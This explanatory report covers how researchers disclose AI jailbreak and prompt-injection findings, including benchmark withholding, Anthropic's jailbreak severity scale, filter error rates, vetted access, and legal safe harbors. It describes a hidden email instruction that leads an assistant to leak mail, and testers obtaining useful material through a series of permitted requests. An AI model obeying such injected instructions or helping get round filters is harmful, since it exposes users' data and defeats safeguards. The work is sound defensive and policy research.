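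If a flaw has no fix, attackers can use a published attack string for years, but users also have a greater need for a warning. A researcher can usually meet both concerns by announcing the weakness and withholding the string.

MLCommons treats every release as irreversible and judges material by the worst harm that could realistically follow rather than the typical harm, which favors withholding. For each type of harmful content it asks, among other things, whether the content has any lawful use, how skilled the likely attackers are, and whether they lack information or physical materials. It scrutinized information about weapons of mass destruction especially closely because specialized knowledge is a large part of what attackers lack. MLCommons expects never to publish results on this topic that are more detailed than averages across all the models in a test.

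MLCommons reached a different conclusion about child sexual exploitation, the one category in which the content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts said that results for each model would help organizations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons plans to publish them in future versions. The two decisions are consistent because those organizations can use the results, whereas a list of models that help with weapons would be useful to few people besides attackers.

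For now, MLCommons doesn't publish individual models' results for specific types of harm because it decided that figures this sensitive need margins of error, which it can't yet calculate properly. The benchmark has only 24 starting prompts for each type of harm, and the AI system that grades the answers still makes more mistakes than its developers want.

The restrictions make it hard for outsiders to evaluate the results. The share of unsafe answers across eight open-weight models rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them, but three large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Those models may have been robust, misunderstood the altered prompts, or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. The grader may also have made mistakes. Someone with the prompts and answers could investigate, but readers have the grading rules and measured error rates without the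 attacks, the grader's component models or its exact settings.

MLCommons keeps the complete records for authorized auditors and researchers. One of its own member organizations has reviewed the attacks under this arrangement, which is better than no review but not fully independent.

### Scoring a jailbreak before and after publication

When Fable 5 returned after the export order, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks used for hacking. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It adds up scores on four axes:

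- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 means that it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or task it works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
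- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. It gets full marks if it is public, and 0 if it took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for example if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it.

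Anthropic's example of the highest jailbreak rating, CJS-4, is a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards for many hacking tasks, and its example of the lowest, CJS-0, is a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a model to identify software flaws other available models miss. It works on several kinds of flaw but takes some skill to use. The scores below are illustrative and assume all four axes run from 0 to 4.

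| Axis | She reports it privately | She publishes the attack string | She also publishes a tool that automates it | Other models can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 1 | 3 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | 4 | Not scored |
| Result | 6 points | 10 points | 12 points | CJS-0 |

Publishing the string adds four points, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. The rating for ease of weaponization stays the same because it is based on the assumption that the attacker already has the technique. That rating rises only if the researcher publishes a tool that does the skilled part for the attacker. The extra points raise the overall level only if the original total was close enough to the next band.

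Researchers can also use the scale to decide what to publish, though that isn't its main purpose. A researcher can score her finding twice, once as a secret and once as if it were public. If the second score is much higher, she has a good reason to withhold the string. If the capability gain is zero, both scores are CJS-0, and the scale gives her no reason to withhold anything.

However, the reliability of a zero depends on the tests behind it. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would probably score zero, but Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. Under the draft scale, a company could stop scoring after a few easy tests, so whoever assigns a zero should report which tasks they tried.

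The gain also depends on when someone measures it. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had gotten a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same behavior today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Since the scale measures what a jailbreak adds rather than the total harm, a researcher who published a dangerous output could eventually lower the score of the jailbreak that produced it, because attackers would no longer need the jailbreak.

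The discoverability axis has a different problem, because an easy technique reported in confidence seems to qualify for two scores. A technique that is very easy to find gets full marks, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0. Full marks make more sense here, because other people may find the technique next week. Scoring it 0 would also give the company a reason to treat the report as less urgent, and the researcher a reason to publish to get attention.

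Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft jailbreak scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave the security industry a common way to describe severity, but many organizations used its scores alone to decide what to fix first, even though the scores don't show whether attackers are using a flaw or how important the affected system is. The jailbreak scale has a similar gap, because the same jailbreak is minor in a customer service chatbot but major in an agent that controls a company's servers.

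The blog also objects that companies are writing the scale used to rate their own models. It favors moving the work to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The author discloses being a founding member of that project, but the concern about independence is sound. It applies equally to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. In November 2026 the Forum proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

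Anthropic's scale can't replace the MLCommons criteria. It covers only hacking, so it doesn't score the email injection or a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons. Its breadth axis counts tasks and targets, not models, so a jailbreak that works on five companies' products can score the same as one that works on only one. Transferability matters a great deal to a researcher deciding what to publish, because other companies may not have started on a fix.

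### What conferences require

Conferences can influence these decisions because researchers need to get their papers accepted. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply. The table shows three of them: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

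| Item | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate ethics section | Required | Required | Conditional or encouraged |
| Weighing benefits against harms | Required | Conditional or encouraged | Required |
| Steps to reduce harm | Required | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged |
| Discussion of misuse | Conditional or encouraged | Not listed | Not listed |
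| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged | Conditional or encouraged |

USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. Authors must identify who could benefit or suffer from the work, weigh the harms and explain why they decided to go ahead. They must also list what they did to reduce the harms or, if they did nothing, the risks that remain. NDSS tells authors to "anticipate and address potential negative consequences" of publishing as well as of doing the research. The EuroS&P and AsiaCCS conferences cover ethics in a sentence or two, which leaves authors to guess what reviewers want.

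Most of the 54 papers predate these rules and would not have met them. Only 20 had a separate ethics section, and four explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision. Earlier peer review doesn't seem to have made authors more careful. The preprints were about one and a half times as likely to discuss ethics as the papers from the publication database, though with so few papers the difference could be due to chance.

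Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by writing more. Someone who tests a hacking program on an isolated network usually needs no ethics review, and someone who uses only known attacks has no new flaw to disclose. At USENIX Security, such an author could name the people at risk, admit that criminals might use the program, explain why the benefits outweigh the risks and release the whole program. Writing this would at least force the author to make and defend a decision. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask authors directly about release conditions, advice for defenders and reports of bypassed safeguards.

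Happe and Cito argue that a norm does not, by itself, get researchers to deal with harm. As support, they cite an audit of the statements that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had authors write about the broader impact of their work.

Rules on sharing can also push researchers towards release. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that compares jailbreaks, makes open release a condition of submission, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. A researcher with a dangerous new jailbreak therefore has to publish the prompts or stay out of the comparison. The requirement makes it harder to claim false success rates, but it applies equally to an attack on an old open model and one that still works on a product with millions of users.

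MLCommons suggests checking results without publishing the attacks, through a confidential appendix for reviewers, a secure archive, or tests by a third party. Authors can also deposit a dated copy of the withheld material, which protects their credit if someone else publishes the same attack first. The confidential appendix is probably the easiest option for a conference to adopt. Reviewers could run the attacks and confirm that they work. Later readers would still have to trust the reviewers, so the conference should keep the appendix and set a date for reconsidering its release. By then the affected models may be out of service, and the attacks may be useful only to people checking the paper.

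## Can automated filters tell research from an attack?

A researcher who includes an attack string in a paper has to get it past software that looks for attacks. The AI model she uses for testing and writing has its own filters, an email scanner may check the draft, and a hosting site may check the paper and its data when she posts them. It is hard for any of these programs to distinguish the paper from an attack, because the paper contains the attack it quotes.

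### The same words in a paper and in an inbox

A paper about the manager's email assistant might quote the instruction hidden in the sales pitch. A filter that looks only at wording can't distinguish the paper from the pitch. Ignoring attacks inside quotation marks wouldn't solve this, because an attacker can add quotation marks too, along with a title, an abstract and a reference list.

Research and attack texts differ in who wrote them, for whom and why. A person usually sees this immediately, but a program has to infer it from the text, which an attacker controls, and from any information it has about the sender.

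If someone asks an AI assistant to summarize a paper that quotes an attack, the assistant may follow the quoted instruction. Labeling the instruction as an example gives only limited protection, because such labels have little effect on models. Most quoted attacks will probably fail on products other than the one they were written for, but a template that also works on other products is riskier to quote.

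### Making an example inert

Malware researchers have long kept samples in password-protected archives so that nobody runs one by accident, and added brackets to web addresses so that nobody can click on them. Similar methods work for prompts, but each has a drawback for the reader.

| Method | What it prevents | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the outside address and the requested action with harmless ones | Damage, if an assistant obeys | The exact text of the original |
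| Break up the words with extra characters | Matches by simple scanners | Easy copying, and some accuracy when they put the text back together |
| Print the text as a picture | Reading by programs that handle only text | Searching, copying and the use of screen readers |
| Move the strings to a password-protected file | Reading by an assistant that summarizes the paper | Convenience, and sometimes the file itself, if a mail system rejects archives it can't open |

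None of these is certain to work. Many models can read pictures, and a capable model may understand the text despite extra characters. A harmless address protects the manager even if her assistant follows the instructions, but a filter may still flag the text.

For most papers, it is probably best to print each string with a harmless address and put the exact strings in a separate, password-protected file. If the paper includes the password, anyone can still open the file, so it should remain "published" under export law. The authors can also print a hash of each original string so readers can confirm they have the right text.

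### Anthropic's four categories

When a researcher uses a commercial model to write test scripts, its filters screen her requests long before anyone sees her paper. In July 2026 Anthropic explained which hacking-related requests it had trained Fable 5's classifiers to block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, evading antivirus software, removing stolen data | Block everything |
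| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming, bug bounty work, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block by default |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analyzing malware, security training | Allow, apart from mistakes |

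Anthropic acknowledged that security professionals do the high-risk work every day. It wrote that legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is doing the work and under what authority, which a classifier can't establish by reading the request. The attackers in Talos's logs often just claimed to have permission. Anthropic therefore chose to block the high-risk work for everyone until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be trustworthy.

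The list doesn't mention prompt injection, so it is hard to predict how the classifiers would treat the email attack. They might treat writing the hidden instruction as red teaming, which they block by default, or even as data exfiltration, although the mailbox in her experiment is a dummy. A high-level account of the attack should be acceptable, since the benign category includes "news, policy, and high-level descriptions". She is therefore most likely to have trouble when she builds the experiment or asks for help with the technical parts of the paper.

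### The safety margin and the classifier of July 2026

Anthropic blocks requests it thinks are harmful, along with a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A request therefore has to look very clearly safe to get through. A larger margin blocks more harmful requests, but also more innocent ones.

The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks like Amazon's, which don't get past it. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It expected the extra blocks to frustrate users, but wanted to offer the model's other abilities widely.

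When Fable 5 returned after the June export order, Anthropic added a classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but produces more false positives in routine coding. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

This looks like a bad tradeoff if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic said, because blocking it prevented little harm while the false positives affected everyone who writes code. But the export controls may not have been lifted without the new classifier, and an 18-day shutdown had been worse for the same users.

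In July, Luta Security published Moussouris's complaint about the new classifier. Moussouris also argued that attackers could switch to foreign and open-weight models, and that every American developer was under pressure to adopt overly sensitive filters to avoid facing export controls itself. Some developers complained that ordinary programming terms such as "unsafe" and "hook" could trigger the filters. These accounts are anecdotal, but they fit Anthropic's own description of the margin.

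When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so she may still get an answer. This may be a minor nuisance for someone fixing a bug, but someone measuring how Fable 5 responds to attacks can't use another model's answer and has to remove it from her results.

Limits that users can't see are worse for research than visible ones, because a researcher may blame the model or her own method when a safeguard has weakened an answer. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would make visible its safeguards on using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models, after open-source researchers and AI safety experts protested. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

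Visible filters also make results harder to compare over time. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a test without the classifiers measures a model the public can't use, while a test with them measures a system that Anthropic can retune at any time. A paper about attacks on such a model should therefore give its test dates and the number of blocked requests.

### How the policy has changed

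Anthropic relaxed part of the policy on September 1, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says all users may now ask the model to find flaws in source code, including difficult ones. The policy still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. Whether a user has the source code is a sensible but imperfect proxy for intent, since researchers often examine commercial products without it.

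The model also has a two-stage filter. A small program called a probe examines the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags conversations related to hacking. A second AI model then reads the flagged conversations and uses both their content and the probe's result to decide whether to block them. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks far less defensive coding work than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

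Exploit writing, red teaming and penetration testing remained off limits to ordinary users. Anthropic's outside tests show why it is hard to restrict this work fairly. In ten sessions, testers from the company Trajectory Labs got useful material through requests that were each permitted, while the filters blocked requests that stated the objective. None of those sessions produced a working exploit without help from a second, weaker model. Honest researchers normally explain what they are trying to do, and in these tests doing so made a block more likely.

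Tests of this kind can also count it as a success when a safeguard wrongly blocks a researcher. The testing company Gray Swan had an automated attacker try to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information on only two, both dual-use. That is an impressive result for the safeguards, but a professional with a good reason to ask one of the other 98 dual-use questions might not get an answer either.

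In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which blocked about 60% fewer hacking-related requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust, and that they still block penetration testing and exploit generation. The complaints of July were about a stricter system than the one users have now, but the 60% figure doesn't measure how many of the requests still blocked come from people with legitimate work to do.

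### Vetted access and who is left out

If a filter can't identify the user, a company can check identities separately. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) loosens the hacking safeguards for vetted people and organizations. Since October the program has had three tiers, and all three include the more permissive Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and confirming reported flaws | Organizations and individuals |
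| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Organizations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and the most severe techniques | Organizations, for up to 25 users, with US government involvement in the review |

An individual applicant needs a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of her security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The program explicitly covers independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure, so someone who finds flaws in her spare time can qualify.

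Moussouris predicted in July that most defenders would never qualify for Mythos. The October rules make that less likely, since individuals can now apply. But Anthropic gives no approval rates, so it is hard to say how many small teams have benefited. Large organizations can also use Mythos through Anthropic's code-scanning product, which is open to all its enterprise customers.

Independent researchers still can't get approval to write exploits or attack tools, however good their record. The rule makes some sense, because an organization can supervise its staff and has more to lose. But much jailbreak research comes from individuals, and a bug bounty hunter often has to write an exploit to prove a flaw is real.

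University laboratories can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access as organizations, but the program's evidence rules describe in-house red teams, testing firms and government teams. A professor with three doctoral students may have published excellent attacks without having a named testing team, an audited security program or company-controlled laptops. A university's own red team could qualify more easily than its researchers who study these attacks.

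In an earlier October version of its rules, Anthropic also said an organization might not get access if it worked mainly on something other than defense, or operated in a country where the authorities could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It is reasonable to worry about diversion, but these criteria can exclude a good researcher because of where she works.

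Members usually have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Some organizations have an exemption, but an individual researcher probably won't. If she uses the program to study a flaw in an Anthropic competitor's product, Anthropic will hold a copy of her unpublished attack. If she has promised the competitor secrecy, she should check whether her promise allows Anthropic to keep that copy.

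Anthropic warns that even approved members may have permitted work refused, and approval doesn't change its safeguards on biology. A researcher looking for jailbreaks that produce biological information has to use the separate bounty program, which has a nondisclosure agreement.

OpenAI has a similar program called Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on April 30, two weeks after Anthropic's program began. The newsletter's author was blocked by Claude one morning and approved that afternoon. One quick approval proves little about the program as a whole, but it shows that an identity check can resolve a case the filter couldn't.

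### Scanners and the arithmetic of rare attacks

A vetted account doesn't help the researcher when she emails her draft to a co-author or the affected company. The recipient's mail scanner has little information about her and may treat the quoted injection as a real one. If the company uses an AI assistant to sort vulnerability reports, the assistant may try to follow the instruction in the quoted text. She can avoid both problems by describing the attack in the email and submitting the exact text through the company's reporting form, if the people who run the form have considered the same risk.

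When Google researchers searched web pages for prompt injections, they found an "overwhelming number" of false positives, many of them in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. SecurityWeek reports that they searched a public archive of the web for known patterns, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove the false positives. Some of the remaining injections were malicious, but most were pranks, tricks to improve search rankings, attempts to keep AI agents away or helpful guidance for agents.

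Even if a filter is very accurate, most of its alarms can be false because real attacks are rare. Suppose a filter checks a million texts, of which 100 are live attacks and 5,000 quote attacks for research. The rates below are illustrative.

| Type of text | Number | Share flagged | Flags | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live attacks | 100 | 99% | 99 | 4.7% |
| Research that quotes attacks | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 47.8% |
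| Everything else | 994,900 | 0.1% | 995 | 47.5% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 2,094 | 100% |

Fewer than one in 20 of the texts the scanner flags are live attacks, and nearly half are research. Blocking every flagged text would stop about 20 harmless texts for each attack.

The seller of this scanner could truthfully advertise that it catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.2% of harmless texts. But it wrongly flags 20% of research texts, compared with 0.1% of ordinary texts. Anyone who tests a filter should therefore report the false-flag rate for research separately.

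Making the scanner better at recognizing research would help researchers a great deal but the operator much less. If it flagged only 2% of research texts, there would be 900 fewer false flags, but live attacks would still make up only 8% of all flagged texts. Even if it never flagged research, that share would be only 9%, because a tiny error rate on nearly a million ordinary texts still produces 995 false flags.

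A second check helps more. Suppose a slower, more thorough model reviews the 2,094 flagged texts, confirms 95% of the live attacks and clears 90% of the rest. That leaves about 294 flags, of which 94 (32%) are live attacks, but the second check misses five attacks that the first one flagged. The improvement would be smaller if the second model made the same mistakes about quotations as the first, which is likely if neither has information about who wrote the text.

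Published error rates suggest that the example isn't too pessimistic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding, recording whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

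If a scanner with the 94% and 1% rates checked the million texts above, it would catch 94 attacks and wrongly flag 9,999 other texts, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be a live attack. This comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues tested their method on conversations, not documents, and compared it with another classifier's verdicts rather than proven cases of misuse. Harmful conversations may also be more common than one in 10,000. Their method is better suited to choosing texts for human review than to blocking them automatically, and they report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

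Willison calls a filter that stops 99% of prompt injections "effectively worthless" as a security measure, because an attacker needs only one success to steal private data. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. "Worthless" is too harsh for a filter that stops careless attackers or alerts someone after the first few attempts. But Willison is right that a determined attacker can reword a message until it passes, which a researcher can't do when she has to quote an attack exactly.

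Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the attacks keep evolving. Defenders will have to keep changing their scanners, so a draft that reaches a colleague this month may be blocked next month.

### Where the work is posted

The complaints about Fable 5 concern people who couldn't use a model as they wished. That can delay a paper or make it worse, but it doesn't stop anyone from publishing one. A researcher can still write the technical sections herself and test an open-weight model on her own computer. Evidence that filters or moderators block publication has to come from the sites where people post their work, and the best-known cases on those sites predate current AI systems.

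In March 2021 GitHub removed a demonstration exploit for newly disclosed flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. The researcher Nguyen Jang had posted it about a week after Microsoft released patches. GitHub said it removed the code after receiving reports about it, and that attackers were actively using the flaws. Critics objected that patches were available and that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had an interest in the matter. Others thought the removal was reasonable because tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched.

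GitHub then asked for public comments and published new rules that June. The rules expressly allow dual-use security research, including exploits and malware samples, but prohibit using GitHub to support an attack in progress, for example by delivering malware from its pages. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict particular material. It prefers to do this by temporarily requiring visitors to log in, and owners can appeal.

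GitHub's rules suit attack strings well because they depend on how someone uses the material. A research project can include a file of injections, but putting the same text in a project's instructions to hijack visitors' coding assistants supports an attack. A scanner that checks only the text can't distinguish these uses, so GitHub needs people to review disputed cases.

Hugging Face prohibits code designed to damage computers or break into them. It also scans uploaded files for malware, but prompts written in English contain none. Instead of removing a dataset, authors can require visitors to identify themselves and wait for approval before downloading it, although export law gives restricted datasets less protection than public ones. In June 2022 the site itself disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board, after other researchers objected. That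 dispute was about offensive output rather than an attack technique.

Abdelnabi and colleagues were able to post their contest's attack prompts on these sites in bulk, but their release doesn't show how many smaller projects moderators have removed.

Video sites have been less predictable. In 2019 YouTube's rules prohibited videos that showed how to bypass secure computer systems or steal credentials. That July it penalized Null Byte, a channel that teaches computer security, for one of its lessons. The penalty kept the presenter, Kody Kinzie, from posting a new video about launching fireworks over Wi-Fi. After security researchers protested publicly, YouTube restored the lesson and called the removal a mistake. A student with 40 subscribers, without Kinzie's audience to draw attention to the error, would have had to rely on the ordinary appeal process.

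## Which contracts and laws restrict researchers, and which protect them?

AI companies' terms of service have been a more immediate obstacle to jailbreak research than any statute. A company can close a researcher's account under the terms she accepted when she signed up, and she can then no longer test its model unless the company also lets people download it.

### Seven companies' terms

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. All seven prohibited certain uses, and anyone who broke the usage policy also broke the terms of service, so the company could close their account or sue them. The companies wrote these rules to stop abuse, but researchers have to request prohibited content to test whether a safeguard blocks it. Cohere did permit adversarial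 attacks if the tester reported any prohibited output immediately and used it only to document the attack responsibly.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during research in the public interest. It omits most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check how often this happened or whether the companies had good reasons. It does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who was studying whether Midjourney's image generator copied other people's work. Midjourney banned him, then banned the two accounts he opened to finish the project, and didn't refund his subscriptions. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process at the time.

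Longpre and colleagues also drew on informal conversations with people who test AI systems. Many wait to see what happens to others before they start. Some may choose milder attacks than they would like, or share their findings only with close contacts because they don't know what they are allowed to publish. This evidence may understate how much researchers are deterred, because the conversations left out anyone too worried to do the research. It may also overstate it, because the participants had an interest in the protections that the paper proposes.

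More than 350 AI researchers and professionals signed an open letter supporting the proposal. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, and a group of academics cited the number of signatures as evidence of a broad chilling effect in a submission to the US Copyright Office (HPC and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024). The signatures show that many people shared the concern, but not how many had dropped a project.

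Account suspensions helped limit the scope of at least one jailbreak study. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a team that tested jailbreaks on several chatbots but left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because Ernie worked best in Chinese and partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts, which made extensive testing infeasible. The team also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no such trouble.

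Account bans can also influence which models people study. Longpre and colleagues found that most outside testing concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test without an account. A company that enforces its terms strictly may therefore face less scrutiny than a lenient one, even if its model is no safer.

### The legal and technical safe harbors

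Longpre and colleagues ask companies to promise a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorized under computer crime law, waive any terms of use that prohibit it, and say publicly that the research was in good faith if someone else sued the researcher. Under the technical safe harbor, which protects researchers' accounts, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, offer an independent appeal, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

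In return, the researcher would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Both promises would cover anything the usage policy normally prohibits, including jailbreaks. The company also couldn't be the only judge of good faith, as Anthropic and Meta were under their policies at the time.

An appendix to the paper sketches how the technical safe harbor could work. Suppose the researcher who found the flaw in the manager's email assistant plans to send it 5,000 injections in March. She registers her name, her university, her account key, the topics and the dates. When the company's monitoring flags her account, an employee looks up her registration and checks that her requests fit the plan and that she hasn't published flaws without notice. If the company still has doubts, it can suspend the account, but it must contact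 her university and explain why. She can then appeal to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days to decide.

One objection to a safe harbor is that attackers would also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what people did, which someone can examine afterwards. That is a good answer for lawsuits, because courts decide after the fact anyway. It is weaker for accounts, because closing a user's account a month later would not take back any instructions for a biological weapon she had obtained.

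The registration scheme reduces that risk, but it relies on the researcher's affiliation. This conflicts with the paper's preference for judging conduct over identity, and someone without a university or recognized organization would be unlikely to qualify. The paper also suggests letting universities approve their own researchers and take responsibility for misuse. This would reduce companies' influence over who studies them, though a university that could be blamed for an attack might approve only cautious projects.

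### What companies have adopted

OpenAI responded first, extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper in early 2024, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. In its bug bounty terms as of July 2024, OpenAI promised safe harbor for research on "model issues", although it paid nothing for jailbreaks. Researchers had to keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorized their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

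A year after the proposal, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Several of these researchers had made the original proposal, so they were judging companies against their own standard, but the standard was public and the companies had made few relevant promises.

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies can choose to adopt it and display a banner on their HackerOne page. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a participating company promises not to sue or report researchers for good-faith work, even if the researchers bypass technical protections. Good faith includes testing for any "unintended outcome", not only traditional security flaws.

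The table compares the original proposal with HackerOne's standard text and with the bounty policy that Anthropic published in May 2026.

| Question | Longpre and colleagues' proposal | HackerOne's standard text | Anthropic's public bounty policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover jailbreaks? | Yes | Yes, on the company's own systems | Unclear: no rewards, but Anthropic invites reports by email |
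| Does the company promise not to sue? | Yes | Yes | Yes, subject to its own legal obligations |
| Does it waive its terms of use? | Yes, for the research | Yes, on a limited basis | No express waiver |
| Does it protect accounts? | Yes, with an appeal | No express promise | No express promise |
| Who judges good faith? | Not the company alone | Not specified | Anthropic alone |
| When can the researcher publish? | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | Not specified | After Anthropic's written confirmation |

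HackerOne's text provides most of the legal safe harbor but little of the technical one. A company that waives its terms of use has less reason to suspend a researcher, but it doesn't promise to hear her appeal or restore her account. The protection covers only findings she reports to the company while its program is active, so she can't rely on it if she publishes a jailbreak without reporting it.

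Anthropic still reserves the "sole determination" of whether a researcher acted in good faith, a power that Longpre and colleagues criticized in 2024. It also requires researchers to test "for the sole purpose" of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them to the company. A doctoral student who tests Claude for her dissertation has a second purpose, so on a strict reading she wouldn't qualify. Anthropic's separate disclosure policy of February 2025 excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", although the company invites people to report jailbreaks by email. It would be surprising if Anthropic sued someone for sending such a report, but researchers shouldn't have to rely on that.

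In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty program for safety flaws. It pays for prompt injections that make a user's agent leak data or do something harmful, if they work at least 50% of the time. An injection that works 10% of the time doesn't qualify, even though an attacker who sent it to 1,000 assistants would succeed about 100 times. Jailbreaks are excluded, except in private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. OpenAI makes no promise in the announcement about lawsuits or account suspensions, so a bounty is a poor indication of whether a researcher is safe from legal action.

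A safe harbor also binds only the company that grants it. HackerOne's text includes a warning that the company cannot authorize research on anyone else's system. The manager's assistant may combine several companies' products, so the researcher might need permission from each of them. She can avoid needing some of these permissions by building a copy of the assistant with a downloadable model and dummy mailboxes, but then she can't prove that the real product has the flaw.

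### Computer crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and victims can sue for some kinds of loss. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits.

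A researcher who types a jailbreak into her own account probably doesn't violate the act, even if she violates the company's terms, because she is entitled to use the model. Her position is weaker if the company has banned her and she opens another account, because the company has told her to stay out. An injection test is safe if she sends the message to her own mailbox. If she sends it to a real manager and receives the manager's correspondence, she has taken data from an account she had no permission to enter, even if she intended to write a paper about it.

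The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Its policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. A test on dummy mailboxes fits this definition well. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors.

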